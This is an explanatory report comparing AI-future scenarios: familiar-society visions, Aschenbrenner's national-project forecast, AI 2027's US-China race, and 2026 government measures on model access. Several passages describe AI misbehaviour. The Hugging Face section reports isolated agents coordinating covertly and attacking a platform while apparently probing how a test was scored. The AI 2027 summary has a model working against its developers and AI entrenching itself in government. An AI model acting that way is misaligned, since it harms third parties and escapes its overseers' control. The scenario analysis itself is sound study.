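# AI scenarios in which politics, institutions and culture change as fast as the technology

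## Two ways of imagining society during rapid AI progress

People who write about the future of artificial intelligence often agree that the technology could improve very fast over the next decade or two, but they agree much less about how society would change. In a familiar-society vision, AI improves quickly while government, work and custom stay recognizable. People still have elections, courts, employers and school holidays, along with far better medicine. In a rapid-change scenario, politics, institutions or culture change about as fast as the AI does. A state might take over its leading AI company within months, or most people might lose their place in the economy within a generation. The difference matters to anyone who plans ahead, because the value of a pension or a law degree depends on whether the institutions behind it keep working.

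### The familiar-society vision

The best-known versions come from the heads of two AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, enough to end most cancer and perhaps double the human lifespan. The institutions he describes would be familiar to a reader in 2024. In his scenario, judges keep their posts and use AI as an aid, humans still make economic policy, and democracies gain a lasting advantage, which he calls an "eternal 1991". Sam Altman of OpenAI takes a similar tone in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), writing that the 2030s "may not be wildly different" in what matters most, since people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he thinks a new social contract probably won't arrive all at once and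 that living through the changes will feel "impressive but manageable".

Amodei argues that cures could come much faster than constitutional change because intelligence is only one input among several. Once it is plentiful, the scarce inputs become bottlenecks. Cells take time to grow, some data does not exist yet, and people have laws and habits that a well-behaved AI would respect. He also thinks a tame pace of change is good, and in a footnote he describes his own timetable as "close to the limits of what society can absorb". He offers no measurement of those limits.

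Both essays allow for more social change than they first seem to. Amodei describes what happens if everything goes right, so his essay is more a hope than a forecast, and he concedes that the present economic setup will stop making sense in the long run. Altman's test of familiarity is very easy to pass, because people loved their families and swam in lakes under the pharaohs and would presumably do so under almost any government or economy. His essay also includes developments that could change society much more, such as a decade's research done in a month and robots that build more robots. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 he was already thinking about what comes after superintelligent AI.

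In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), his second long essay, Amodei no longer expects society to stay recognizable by itself, but he still hopes that recognizable government can manage the change. He finds it "deeply unclear" whether social and political systems are mature enough for what is coming, and he repeats his prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In 2024 he had relied on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain by trading even when one is better at everything, to keep people employed for a while. He now thinks the principle starts to break down once AIs are thousands of times more productive, because even tiny costs of dealing with humans would make trading with them not worth it. He also worries about democracy because it depends on the economy needing the population, and that may end.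 Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. The remedies are mostly familiar measures, including progressive taxes, philanthropy, better statistics on job losses and a ban on selling advanced chips to China.

### Why AI progress might be so fast

Compute is the computing power, mostly specialized chips, that companies use to train and run AI. They count it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ of them, according to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. More compute makes better AI, but it needs chip factories and power stations, which take years to build. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and AI can help with the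 research to find them.

The most dramatic predictions come from AI's help with AI research. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement by doing AI research. It is expected to produce superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project tracks the speed-up with a research speed multiplier, which is how many times faster research on algorithms runs with AI help than with humans alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI, including the time for running experiments. In the group's summary of the scenario, the multiplier is 4 when AI outperforms human programmers and 2,000 at superintelligence.

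A large speedup in research can end quickly. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given quality has halved every year. If research then runs 100 times faster, the cost halves every 3.65 days. But if ordinary science had only five to ten halvings left before it hit diminishing returns, the boom would end in 18 to 37 days. In 2024, Amodei expected an even milder boom, because each extra unit of intelligence would help less than the one before. By 2026, he thought AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor without help.

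The definition of the multiplier does not cover courts or parliaments. Research inside a laboratory can run 100 times faster without speeding up legislation, unless something connects the two. The rapid-change scenarios differ mainly in what that connection is.

### Five rapid-change scenarios

In *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, a security threat draws the American state into AI companies. In *AI 2027*, rivalry between the United States and China drives events. In the same group's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) presented on July 9, a deal between those two governments holds AI back. The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* is about emulations, or ems, which are working software copies of particular human brains. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes people losing influence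 step by step, without a sudden takeover.

| Work | Author | Date | What changes | Over what period | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | The US government takes charge of building superintelligence | The 2020s | Forecast and recommendation |
| *AI 2027* | AI Futures Project | April 2025 | AI takes over AI research, and a few officials and executives make the decisions that count | 2025 to about 2030 | Forecast |
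| *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI Futures Project | July 2026 | The US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 | To 2040 | Recommendation |
| *The Age of Em* | Hanson | 2016 | Copied minds do nearly all the work and form their own society | A year or two of calendar time, at an uncertain date | Forecast, if emulation comes first |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Kulveit and colleagues | January 2025 | AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state | No fixed dates | Warning |

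The last column affects what counts as an objection. A missed date counts against AI 2027, whose stated goal is predictive accuracy. It would be odd to object that AI 2040 is unlikely, since it calls itself a recommendation and claims only to be plausible enough to aim for. A reader could also accept AI 2027 as a forecast and Amodei's first essay as a hope without contradiction.

### What "keeping pace" can mean

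Society can keep pace with AI in at least three senses, which are easy to confuse. Decisions can come faster, institutions can change more deeply, or humans can stop making the decisions.

*The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has good examples of both faster decisions and deeper changes. The scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff, and each has two endings. In one ending of Plateau, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a freely downloadable model in December 2027, and a wave of automated hacking follows. By the middle of 2028, the US, the EU and China have passed matching bans on publishing large models. In this case, legislatures do their usual work more quickly. In the same months, the EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers across the member states.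 This change is deeper because it moves power from one body to another, and it would matter just as much if it took ten years.

The darker of AI 2027's two endings is the clearest case of humans ceasing to decide. American leaders put AI to work throughout the military and the government because it performs well and because China is close behind. Eventually the AI has such a hold on the government that a shutdown is very unlikely, even though all the offices still exist. Speed alone is poor evidence that a society is coping, because humans are the slowest part of the process, and a state that had handed its decisions to AI would look like the one that had kept up best.

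The other ending of Plateau comes closest to a familiar society. A giant training run disappoints in 2027, investors leave, and most people get time to adapt. By 2029 AI is one more tool. Society stays recognizable because AI is no longer improving much, whereas Amodei and Altman hope society will stay manageable while AI keeps getting better.

### How people make such scenarios

The AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and taking each period as given when it wrote the next. When the team reached an ending, it scrapped the draft and started again. The team drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies responding to events.

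A session lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, and past players include AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists. It begins at the point in the story, April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers and China has stolen a copy. Most sessions end with superintelligence. Every session includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a world war.

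Games like this can reveal moves that a lone writer would miss, but they are weak evidence of how fast events would unfold. The players begin in a world where the AI already works and the theft has already happened. They have only one afternoon to play, so nobody waits for a budget cycle or a court appeal, and a president may make a decision in ten minutes.

The Centre for Future Generations used a more systematic method. Its staff listed 25 factors that could alter major decisions about AI, kept nine that seemed fairly independent of one another, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One question was whether AI can speed up the whole research process at least threefold, and another was whether the US and China have both launched huge state projects to outrun each other. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The staff threw out combinations that looked inconsistent,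 implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the rest into about ten groups. For instance, they ruled out an arms race without automated research because they thought governments would not treat AI as a security priority unless research was automated. Twenty experts, chosen to exclude anyone with direct ties to industry, then criticized the drafts.

The method gives too little attention to social change. Public backlash is missing from the nine questions because the staff classed it as a cause of other factors, and job loss is missing because they classed it as a consequence. The scenarios differ mostly in the technology, the lead of one developer over another and the conduct of great powers, while society reacts to these. The staff also left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, and openly said they did so for policy relevance, not improbability.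 They assigned no likelihoods, so the lack of a business-as-usual scenario in the set doesn't support the Centre's conclusion that "there is no business-as-usual scenario". That conclusion depends on the separate argument that even wide use of existing AI would change work and culture, which seems reasonable but doesn't establish how fast.

### Why a detailed story is less likely than its parts

Suppose a story needs six things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

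0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

or about 26%, although every single step was a good bet. A story can never be more probable than its least probable step, and an extra detail can only lower the figure or leave it alone. Readers tend to feel the opposite, because detail makes a story vivid. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy.

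The probability of the whole scenario depends a good deal on how much each step makes the later ones more likely. If the first step has an 80% chance, and each of the other five has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a 62% chance. People who believe in an intelligence explosion probably assume something like this, because they think much of the rest follows once AI automates research.

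The AI Futures Project grants that AI 2027 is one of many possible futures, and says that its events could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. It wrote the scenario in detail anyway because filling in the whole picture made the team notice questions and connections it had overlooked, and because concrete predictions let people check years later who was right. The project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* also proposes using specific scenarios to test what a policy would do. A law that makes AI companies liable for harm may look sound in general but achieve nothing in a scenario where nobody can enforce it any longer.

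One such check is already possible, because Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the group, used the same year-by-year method in 2021 to write *What 2026 looks like*. He admitted that he "had to make a bunch of stuff up" to get the detail. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander judges that Kokotajlo got nearly everything right. Alexander also helped write AI 2027, so he is not a neutral referee, but he does list errors. The American government acted sooner than Kokotajlo expected, limiting chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, while a cultural change he predicted, a rise in AI-generated propaganda, did not arrive on schedule. Two cases prove very little, but they suggest that different parts of society change at different speeds.

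Parts of a scenario can be plausible even if the whole sequence is unlikely. Someone who doubts the full sequence in AI 2027 may still think that the theft of a leading model would lead the government to involve itself in the company that built it, and that alone would be a large political change. Each such link is a mechanism by which faster AI could cause faster social change, and it can be examined separately by asking what triggers it, what determines its pace, and where it stalls.

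The Covid vaccines, one of Amodei's examples, are a small test case. The pandemic started the process, and its pace depended on how well the vaccines worked, because a large effect is easier to demonstrate and qualifies for a faster regulatory track. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months, far faster than usual, though Amodei thinks two months would arguably have been enough. The process stalled when some people refused the vaccine. Amodei expects that kind of resistance to fade when each person decides individually, and to do more damage when a whole society has to decide together, as it did with nuclear power.

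## How a security threat brings the state into AI companies

Governments often take years to write rules for a new industry, but they can act within weeks when officials believe the country is in danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, relies on this difference. Its chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that the US government will be running some kind of project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner calls it "an insane proposition" that the government would leave this to a San Francisco startup, and compares the idea to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

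### The steps to a government project

Aschenbrenner's forecast starts with jumps in what AI can do. He expected that by 2025 or 2026 AI would earn large technology companies more than $100 billion a year and solve problems better than people with doctorates. By 2027 or 2028, he thought, AI agents would start widely automating programming and other office work.

Then a security threat frightens people. AI might help a novice make a biological weapon, it might hack critical systems on its own, or Americans might discover that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading AI companies. Aschenbrenner thinks espionage is fairly likely to be a major part of the trigger, because every member of Congress would have a strong opinion about it.

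After the scare, scientists, executives and officials come to agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, is close and that superintelligence will follow. Around 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington turns somber, and people in the Pentagon and Congress ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. The project begins between late 2026 and 2028. The leading companies merge their efforts, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence by 2030.

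His main guess is a joint venture between AI companies, cloud computing companies and the government, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He doesn't rule out literal nationalization, but he does not expect soldiers to occupy OpenAI's offices. The companies would join "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), much as they made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023. In a footnote, he points out that such a project would leave far more in private hands than nuclear weapons programs do, since private companies make parts for nuclear weapons but never possess a finished one.

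Theft is the most important of Aschenbrenner's reasons. A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the AI. Aschenbrenner doubts that a private company could protect the weights from the full effort of Chinese intelligence. He thinks protecting them would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff, guarded data centers and a lot of help from American intelligence agencies.

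He also objects to letting chief executives command what could be the most powerful weapon ever made. Elected governments control armies through courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders, and he trusts these checks because they have lasted for hundreds of years. He writes that the special governance arrangements at AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and took him back within days.

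He argues that a single national project could be safer than competing companies. A company that pauses to study a worrying model may lose to one that doesn't, whereas a national project could use part of its lead to take precautions. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week. He admits that a government project might not be competent either.

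Much of the argument depends on officials moving from fright to agreement. A frightening event convinces them that they should do something, but they still have to agree on what to do. Aschenbrenner uses two historical cases to show that the American state can reach agreement quickly.

### Covid and the atomic bomb

Aschenbrenner recalls that in late February 2020 he was buying masks and betting against the stock market while New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. A few weeks later, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. That figure is correct, since the main relief law, which President Trump signed on March 27, was worth about $2.2 trillion in an economy of about $21 trillion.

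The US government took much longer to act on the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, in August 1939. Roosevelt's administration formed a committee on uranium, but little happened at first. Enrico Fermi, whose experiments were central to the work, waited months for $6,000 in research funding, about $135,000 in today's money. By Aschenbrenner's account, the British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, and the American committee ignored the British report for months. The full-scale effort began in December 1941, 28 months after the letter. Szilard believed that official sluggishness had delayed the project by at least a year.

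The Covid response took weeks to start, while the atomic bomb project took more than two years. The difference matters a great deal because Aschenbrenner expects AI to go from automating office work to superintelligence in about two years. If the warning came in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld a model because of its hacking ability, a national project would have started by June at the speed of the Covid response, or would start in August 2028 at the speed of the bomb project. The two cases make it believable that Washington could mobilize, but they are little help in predicting when.

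Covid also had features that AI may lack. The harm was visible, and newspapers printed the death toll every day. People argued about the remedy, but most governments settled on keeping people apart and replacing their lost income. The legal powers already existed, since governors could declare health emergencies and Congress could spend money. Much of the response gave money to people and businesses, which few people oppose, whereas a national AI project would take control away from some of the richest companies in the world.

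The bomb is a closer match in one way, because nobody had seen the harm when Roosevelt committed to it. But war had begun in Europe within weeks of Einstein's letter, the enemy was obvious, and the remedy was to build the bomb first. There was also no bomb industry to take over. AI already has more than $1 trillion of private funding, tens of thousands of workers, and customers throughout the economy. Officials would have to take control of a working industry, which is much harder than building a secret laboratory.

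Aschenbrenner also chose two cases in which the state did eventually act. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* lists technologies that armies depend on but that the US government mostly left in private hands, including electricity, steel, explosives, computing and the internet. The government was a customer for each, and often not the largest one. On this view, nationalization is costly and isn't needed to keep secrets or a technological lead. This is good evidence against literal seizure but weaker evidence against a partnership like the one with Boeing, which Aschenbrenner himself uses as an example. Boeing's B-29 bomber was a more expensive wartime project than the atomic bomb, and the company stayed private.

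Other critics doubted the first step, that AGI was imminent. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that this claim rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. AI has improved so much since then that this objection has weakened more than the ones about politics.

### From oversight to ownership

A government that wants more control over AI can test models before their release, decide who gets to use them, attach conditions to contracts or order a company to serve the military first. It can go further and merge several companies' research into one project, take shares in the companies or own them outright. Soft nationalization is government control of AI companies through contracts, orders and oversight, without ownership. It can grow one measure at a time as new worries arise, without Congress ever voting on nationalization. This makes it more likely than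 a second Manhattan Project, but it also makes the forecast harder to check, because the change doesn't happen on a single date.

The strongest existing tool is probably the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defense. The president can require a company to accept a government order and fill it before other customers' orders, and can also allocate materials, services and facilities. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the power to allocate might be enough to create a national project without nationalizing any company. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, so if the government reserved the chips for its own project, nobody else could train one.

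Under the law, however, the president can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the defense need can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market. The original law also allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. A president who seizes a company without such a power risks losing in court. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's takeover of steel mills during the Korean War because no law had authorized it.

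There is also some doubt about what the government can order. Federal rules let a company turn down an order for something it doesn't supply. If an AI company sells a model with built-in restrictions, the same model without restrictions might count as a different product.

Licensing, a more ordinary form of control, would require companies to get permission to train or release a model. Just Security, a legal publication, points out that the administration could not lawfully impose this requirement without authority from an existing statute or a new one passed by Congress. Even with a statute, rulemaking is slow unless Congress exempts the regulator from the usual procedures. The government could also try to classify AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act lets it do with nuclear research, but this would raise First Amendment problems because research papers are a form of speech.

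### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The first big confrontation came in 2026, over what the military could do with AI it was already buying. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that the surveillance violated fundamental rights. After months of negotiation, the Pentagon gave the company an ultimatum in February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act.

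When Anthropic refused, Hegseth instead designated the company a supply-chain risk in March under two separate laws and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Trump banned Anthropic across the government. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the designation as unprecedented and reported Anthropic's estimate that it had cost the company billions of dollars in business. Hegseth's two threats had contradictory premises, because the Defense Production Act is for products the military badly needs, while a supply-chain designation is for products it has to keep out.

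The courts then split. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations, finding that Anthropic's products were no meaningful threat to national security and that the government had retaliated unlawfully (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, treats this distinction as central to the ruling. Like any customer, the government can reject a seller's terms, but it can't use its other powers to punish the seller for setting them.

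On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought Hegseth could reasonably worry that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation, and it rejected the claim of retaliation. Because the rulings concern different laws, both can stand. The Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of military contracts, but Lin's order protects the company's other business.

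On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that the company had support from former CIA director Leon Panetta and Catholic theologians. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that a rehearing was likely. He found three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

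The dispute partly fits Aschenbrenner's forecast. The Pentagon insisted that a private company should not decide how the military uses its most powerful tools, which is close to his point about the chain of command. But he expected the state to draw the leading companies into a national effort, partly because he thought it would take the dangers more seriously, whereas here the state shut out a leading company because the company's restrictions were too strict.

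### Deciding who may use a new model

The frightening demonstration came in April 2026, when Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. It restricted the model because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Epoch AI, a research institute, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

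Officials moved fairly quickly. On May 5, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release (AI Law Wiki, 2026). Later that month, the White House prepared an executive order on advanced AI and invited executives to the signing, then abruptly postponed it (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump signed a nearly identical version on June 2.

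The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about computer security. Trump told agencies to strengthen their defenses within 30 days and to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. He also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models. The director of the National Security Agency would use a secret benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

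The voluntary approach did not last long. On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos with extra safeguards, and within days the administration intervened. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using the model, while the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the administration had revoked public access altogether because of security fears. The Al Habtoor Research Centre dates the turn away from voluntary review to June 12, ten days after the order. By December, Anthropic was again selling a public model, a newer version called Fable 5.2.

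Next, OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's objection that this should not become "the long-term default". By July 18, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* had called the pattern a "shadow AI policy", in which officials intervene case by case without clear rules.

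According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, officials finished the framework by August 3, almost exactly on the 60-day deadline. The next day they presented it to companies at the White House. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). It was still unpublished on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

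Axios' *Scoop* (2026) still reported some of the contents, citing people briefed on the meetings. They said the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. A covered model must also be state of the art and pose a national security risk, but the framework doesn't clearly define either. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it. The result would be a small version of the secure facility that Aschenbrenner imagined.

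Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, not early versions. That timing makes sense for keeping hacking tools from criminals, but it is much less useful for guarding against an intelligence explosion, because a company could use a model for its own research for months before planning to sell it.

The framework is arguably not voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only", and the Foundation for American Innovation predicted this when Trump signed the June order. The events of June support this view, because a company that has watched the government restrict a competitor's product within days of launch has good reason to cooperate, whatever the order says. But the framework lacks the published criteria and right of appeal that a real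 licensing law would have, so it is less predictable for companies.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. A *Brief independent investigation*, published in August by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

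The White House meeting of August 4 came soon after the break-in. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) linked the two, noting that the talks followed several incidents of models apparently going rogue. But Trump had ordered the framework in June, so the break-in can't have caused it. The framework also doesn't fit the problem very well, because the government reviews models shortly before release and the agents did their damage during a company's own test.

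After what it called containment failures by AI agents, the legal research institute LawAI wanted better-suited measures. Its managing director for US law and policy asked for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate, more visibility into how companies use AI internally, and a government able to respond before the next major incident. California took a more traditional approach and sued OpenAI on November 16. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026) reports that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit is slower than an executive order, but a court has to hear evidence and give reasons. In September, while the federal rules were still secret, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported growing concern about AI threats.

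A frightening incident can speed up demands for government action without leading to the kind of takeover Aschenbrenner expected. He pictured Americans fearing China's spies, but in this case the danger came from an American company's own product. If a company loses control of its agents, moving them to the Pentagon would not obviously solve the problem.

### The arguments for and against state control

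Supporters of a larger government role agree with Aschenbrenner about espionage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on a year of work on how to secure a national project, says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI companies. It also notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Worry about China was common in Washington before Aschenbrenner wrote. *National Security Case for AI* (2024) quotes a bipartisan commission's 2021 warning that the United States would probably lose its lead in AI within a decade if it did not act.

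Another argument for public ownership has little to do with espionage. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that both companies began with promises to develop AI for humanity and then gave in to the usual market incentives. They say the government could instead align the models with democratic values, and they cite space and telecommunications as fields where America developed technology for the public good. They propose nationalizing the companies if they fail financially, which would also make them cheaper to buy.

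Partial ownership is a milder version. There was talk in June 2026 of the government taking equity stakes in AI companies. Shares would give it a portion of the profits and perhaps some votes, but they would not by themselves protect a model from theft or establish whether it was safe. They might also make the government a worse regulator, since strict rules would lower the value of its investment.

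The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both nationalization and co-ownership, mainly because officials would have to decide which companies deserve support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses are acceptable. Companies and customers now settle these questions by experimenting, and R Street credits that freedom for America's success in computing and the internet. This argument is persuasive for ordinary products but less persuasive against Aschenbrenner. He claims that superintelligence resembles nuclear weapons more than it resembles the internet, and success with the internet doesn't refute that claim. He would also leave most civilian uses to private companies after an initial period of danger.

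The James Madison Institute worries that, even under light control, the White House could ask a company for favors if the company can't earn revenue from a model until the White House approves it. The first request might be a reasonable safety test, and a later one might concern what the model is allowed to say about politics. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that an administration may be willing to use powers outside a contract to win an argument about it. Secret criteria make such pressure harder to detect.

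RANE, a risk intelligence company, adds that restrictions could backfire by slowing American companies and helping Chinese rivals sell competing models. The framework's exemption for open models makes this more likely, because the strongest open models are Chinese.

Another criticism is that Aschenbrenner is helping to cause what he predicts. *Against Aschenbrenner* calls his account "performative" because, if enough officials see AI as a contest for national survival, they will act in ways that make it one. *America's Superintelligence Project* lends this some support by crediting his essay with bringing the idea of a national project into the mainstream. But the measures of 2026 followed a leap in hacking ability and a quarrel over a contract, and both would probably have caused trouble without his essay.

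The record is also relevant to his trust in constitutional checks. They worked to some extent, because Lin blocked the broadest measures against Anthropic. But her ruling came five months after the designation, and the appeal was still unresolved in late November. The administration, in contrast, intervened over Fable 5 within days of its launch. If AI keeps improving quickly, a check that takes half a year may come too late to matter.

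### How much of the forecast has happened

| Aschenbrenner's forecast | Expected date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A frightening demonstration | By about 2027 | Happened, with Mythos in April and the Hugging Face break-in in July |
| Discovery of Chinese spies in AI companies | By about 2027 | Not the trigger for the measures of 2026 |
| Washington agrees that AGI is close and needs a national project | 2026 or 2027 | Partly: security agencies are involved, but there is no agreed plan |
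| The state controls leading models | Late 2026 to 2028 | Partly: it reviews some models and has limited their release |
| Companies merge into a national effort | Late 2026 to 2028 | Has not happened |
| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | Late 2026 to 2028 | Has not happened |

Aschenbrenner was right that a government elected on promises to leave the industry alone would end up deciding who could use its best products. He was also right about the method, since the companies agreed to a voluntary framework they could hardly refuse and the government nationalized none of them. This is a good result for a forecast made in 2024, when Washington's main AI policies were export controls and voluntary commitments.

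The government's involvement still lacks the features that would make it a "Project". The government has mostly used its power to delay or restrict models that companies built with their own money. It has not pooled their researchers or chips, and the companies still compete. His deadline is the end of 2028, so these parts of the forecast could still come true.

These steps will also be harder because the president can't take them alone. He could restrict a model within days using pressure and existing powers, but Congress would have to provide the trillions of dollars, and a forced merger would give the companies strong reason to sue. The administration has kept pace with AI mainly where it could act without Congress or the courts.

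## How rivalry between states shortens decisions

A foreign rival can make delay look more dangerous than haste, even to officials who would prefer to go slowly. In AI 2027, American leaders fear China and so take only weeks to settle questions that would normally take years, such as who controls the country's computing power. Chinese leaders do much the same because they fear America. The scenario's two endings diverge at a committee vote in October 2027.

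### The road to the vote

The leading American company in the story is OpenBrain, and the leading Chinese company is DeepCent. The AI Futures Project invented both to avoid singling out a real company.

China makes the first big political decision in mid-2026, when its leader, who has long distrusted software companies, concludes that the country is falling too far behind and starts to nationalize AI research. Over the next year, the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent. More than 80% of China's new AI chips go to a guarded zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power station.

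Washington still works at its usual speed. Late in 2026, the Pentagon quietly hires OpenBrain for hacking, data analysis and research, but procurement rules hold up the work. In February 2027, OpenBrain shows officials a model called Agent-2, which is only a little worse at hacking than the best humans. AI rises from fifth to second on the White House's list of priorities, behind whatever crisis is under way. A staffer drafts a memo with options up to nationalization, but the president's advisers from the technology industry talk him out of drastic action.

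Then China steals Agent-2. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, and the president authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. By May, everyone who works on OpenBrain's models has two months to get a security clearance, and some foreigners and people with AI safety sympathies lose their jobs or their access.

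By August, AI is visibly doing most AI research. Officials tighten chip export controls and wiretap OpenBrain's employees. They also draw up plans, not yet used, to take other American companies' data centers under the Defense Production Act and give them to OpenBrain, and to bomb China's data centers. A smaller group considers what to do if an AI escapes control, and diplomats sketch an arms control treaty. The White House would rather extend America's lead, and Chinese overtures to American diplomats fail.

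In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. A whistleblower gives their memo to the New York Times in October. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House responds by amending its contract with OpenBrain, which doesn't require a vote in Congress, to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind.

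### The two endings

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down. OpenBrain restricts Agent-4, shuts it down once the evidence is strong enough, and builds a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. The new model makes research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

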